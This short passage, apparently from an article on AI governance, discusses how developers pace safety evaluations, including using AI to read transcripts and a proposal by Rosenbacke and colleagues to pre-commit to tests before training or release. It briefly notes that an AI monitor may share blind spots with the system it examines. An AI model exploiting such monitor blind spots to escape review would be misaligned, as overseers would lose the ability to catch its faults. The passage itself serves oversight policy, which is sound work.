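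Evaluators can save time by starting during training and by using AI to read transcripts, though the AI may share blind spots with the system it examines. If evaluation is still too slow, the developer has to delay its next large training run or release. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer say in advance which tests and incident reviews it must finish before going ahead. A developer could publish such a rule on its own, but it would fall behind its rivals if only it followed the rule, so a binding version would have to cover several developers at once.
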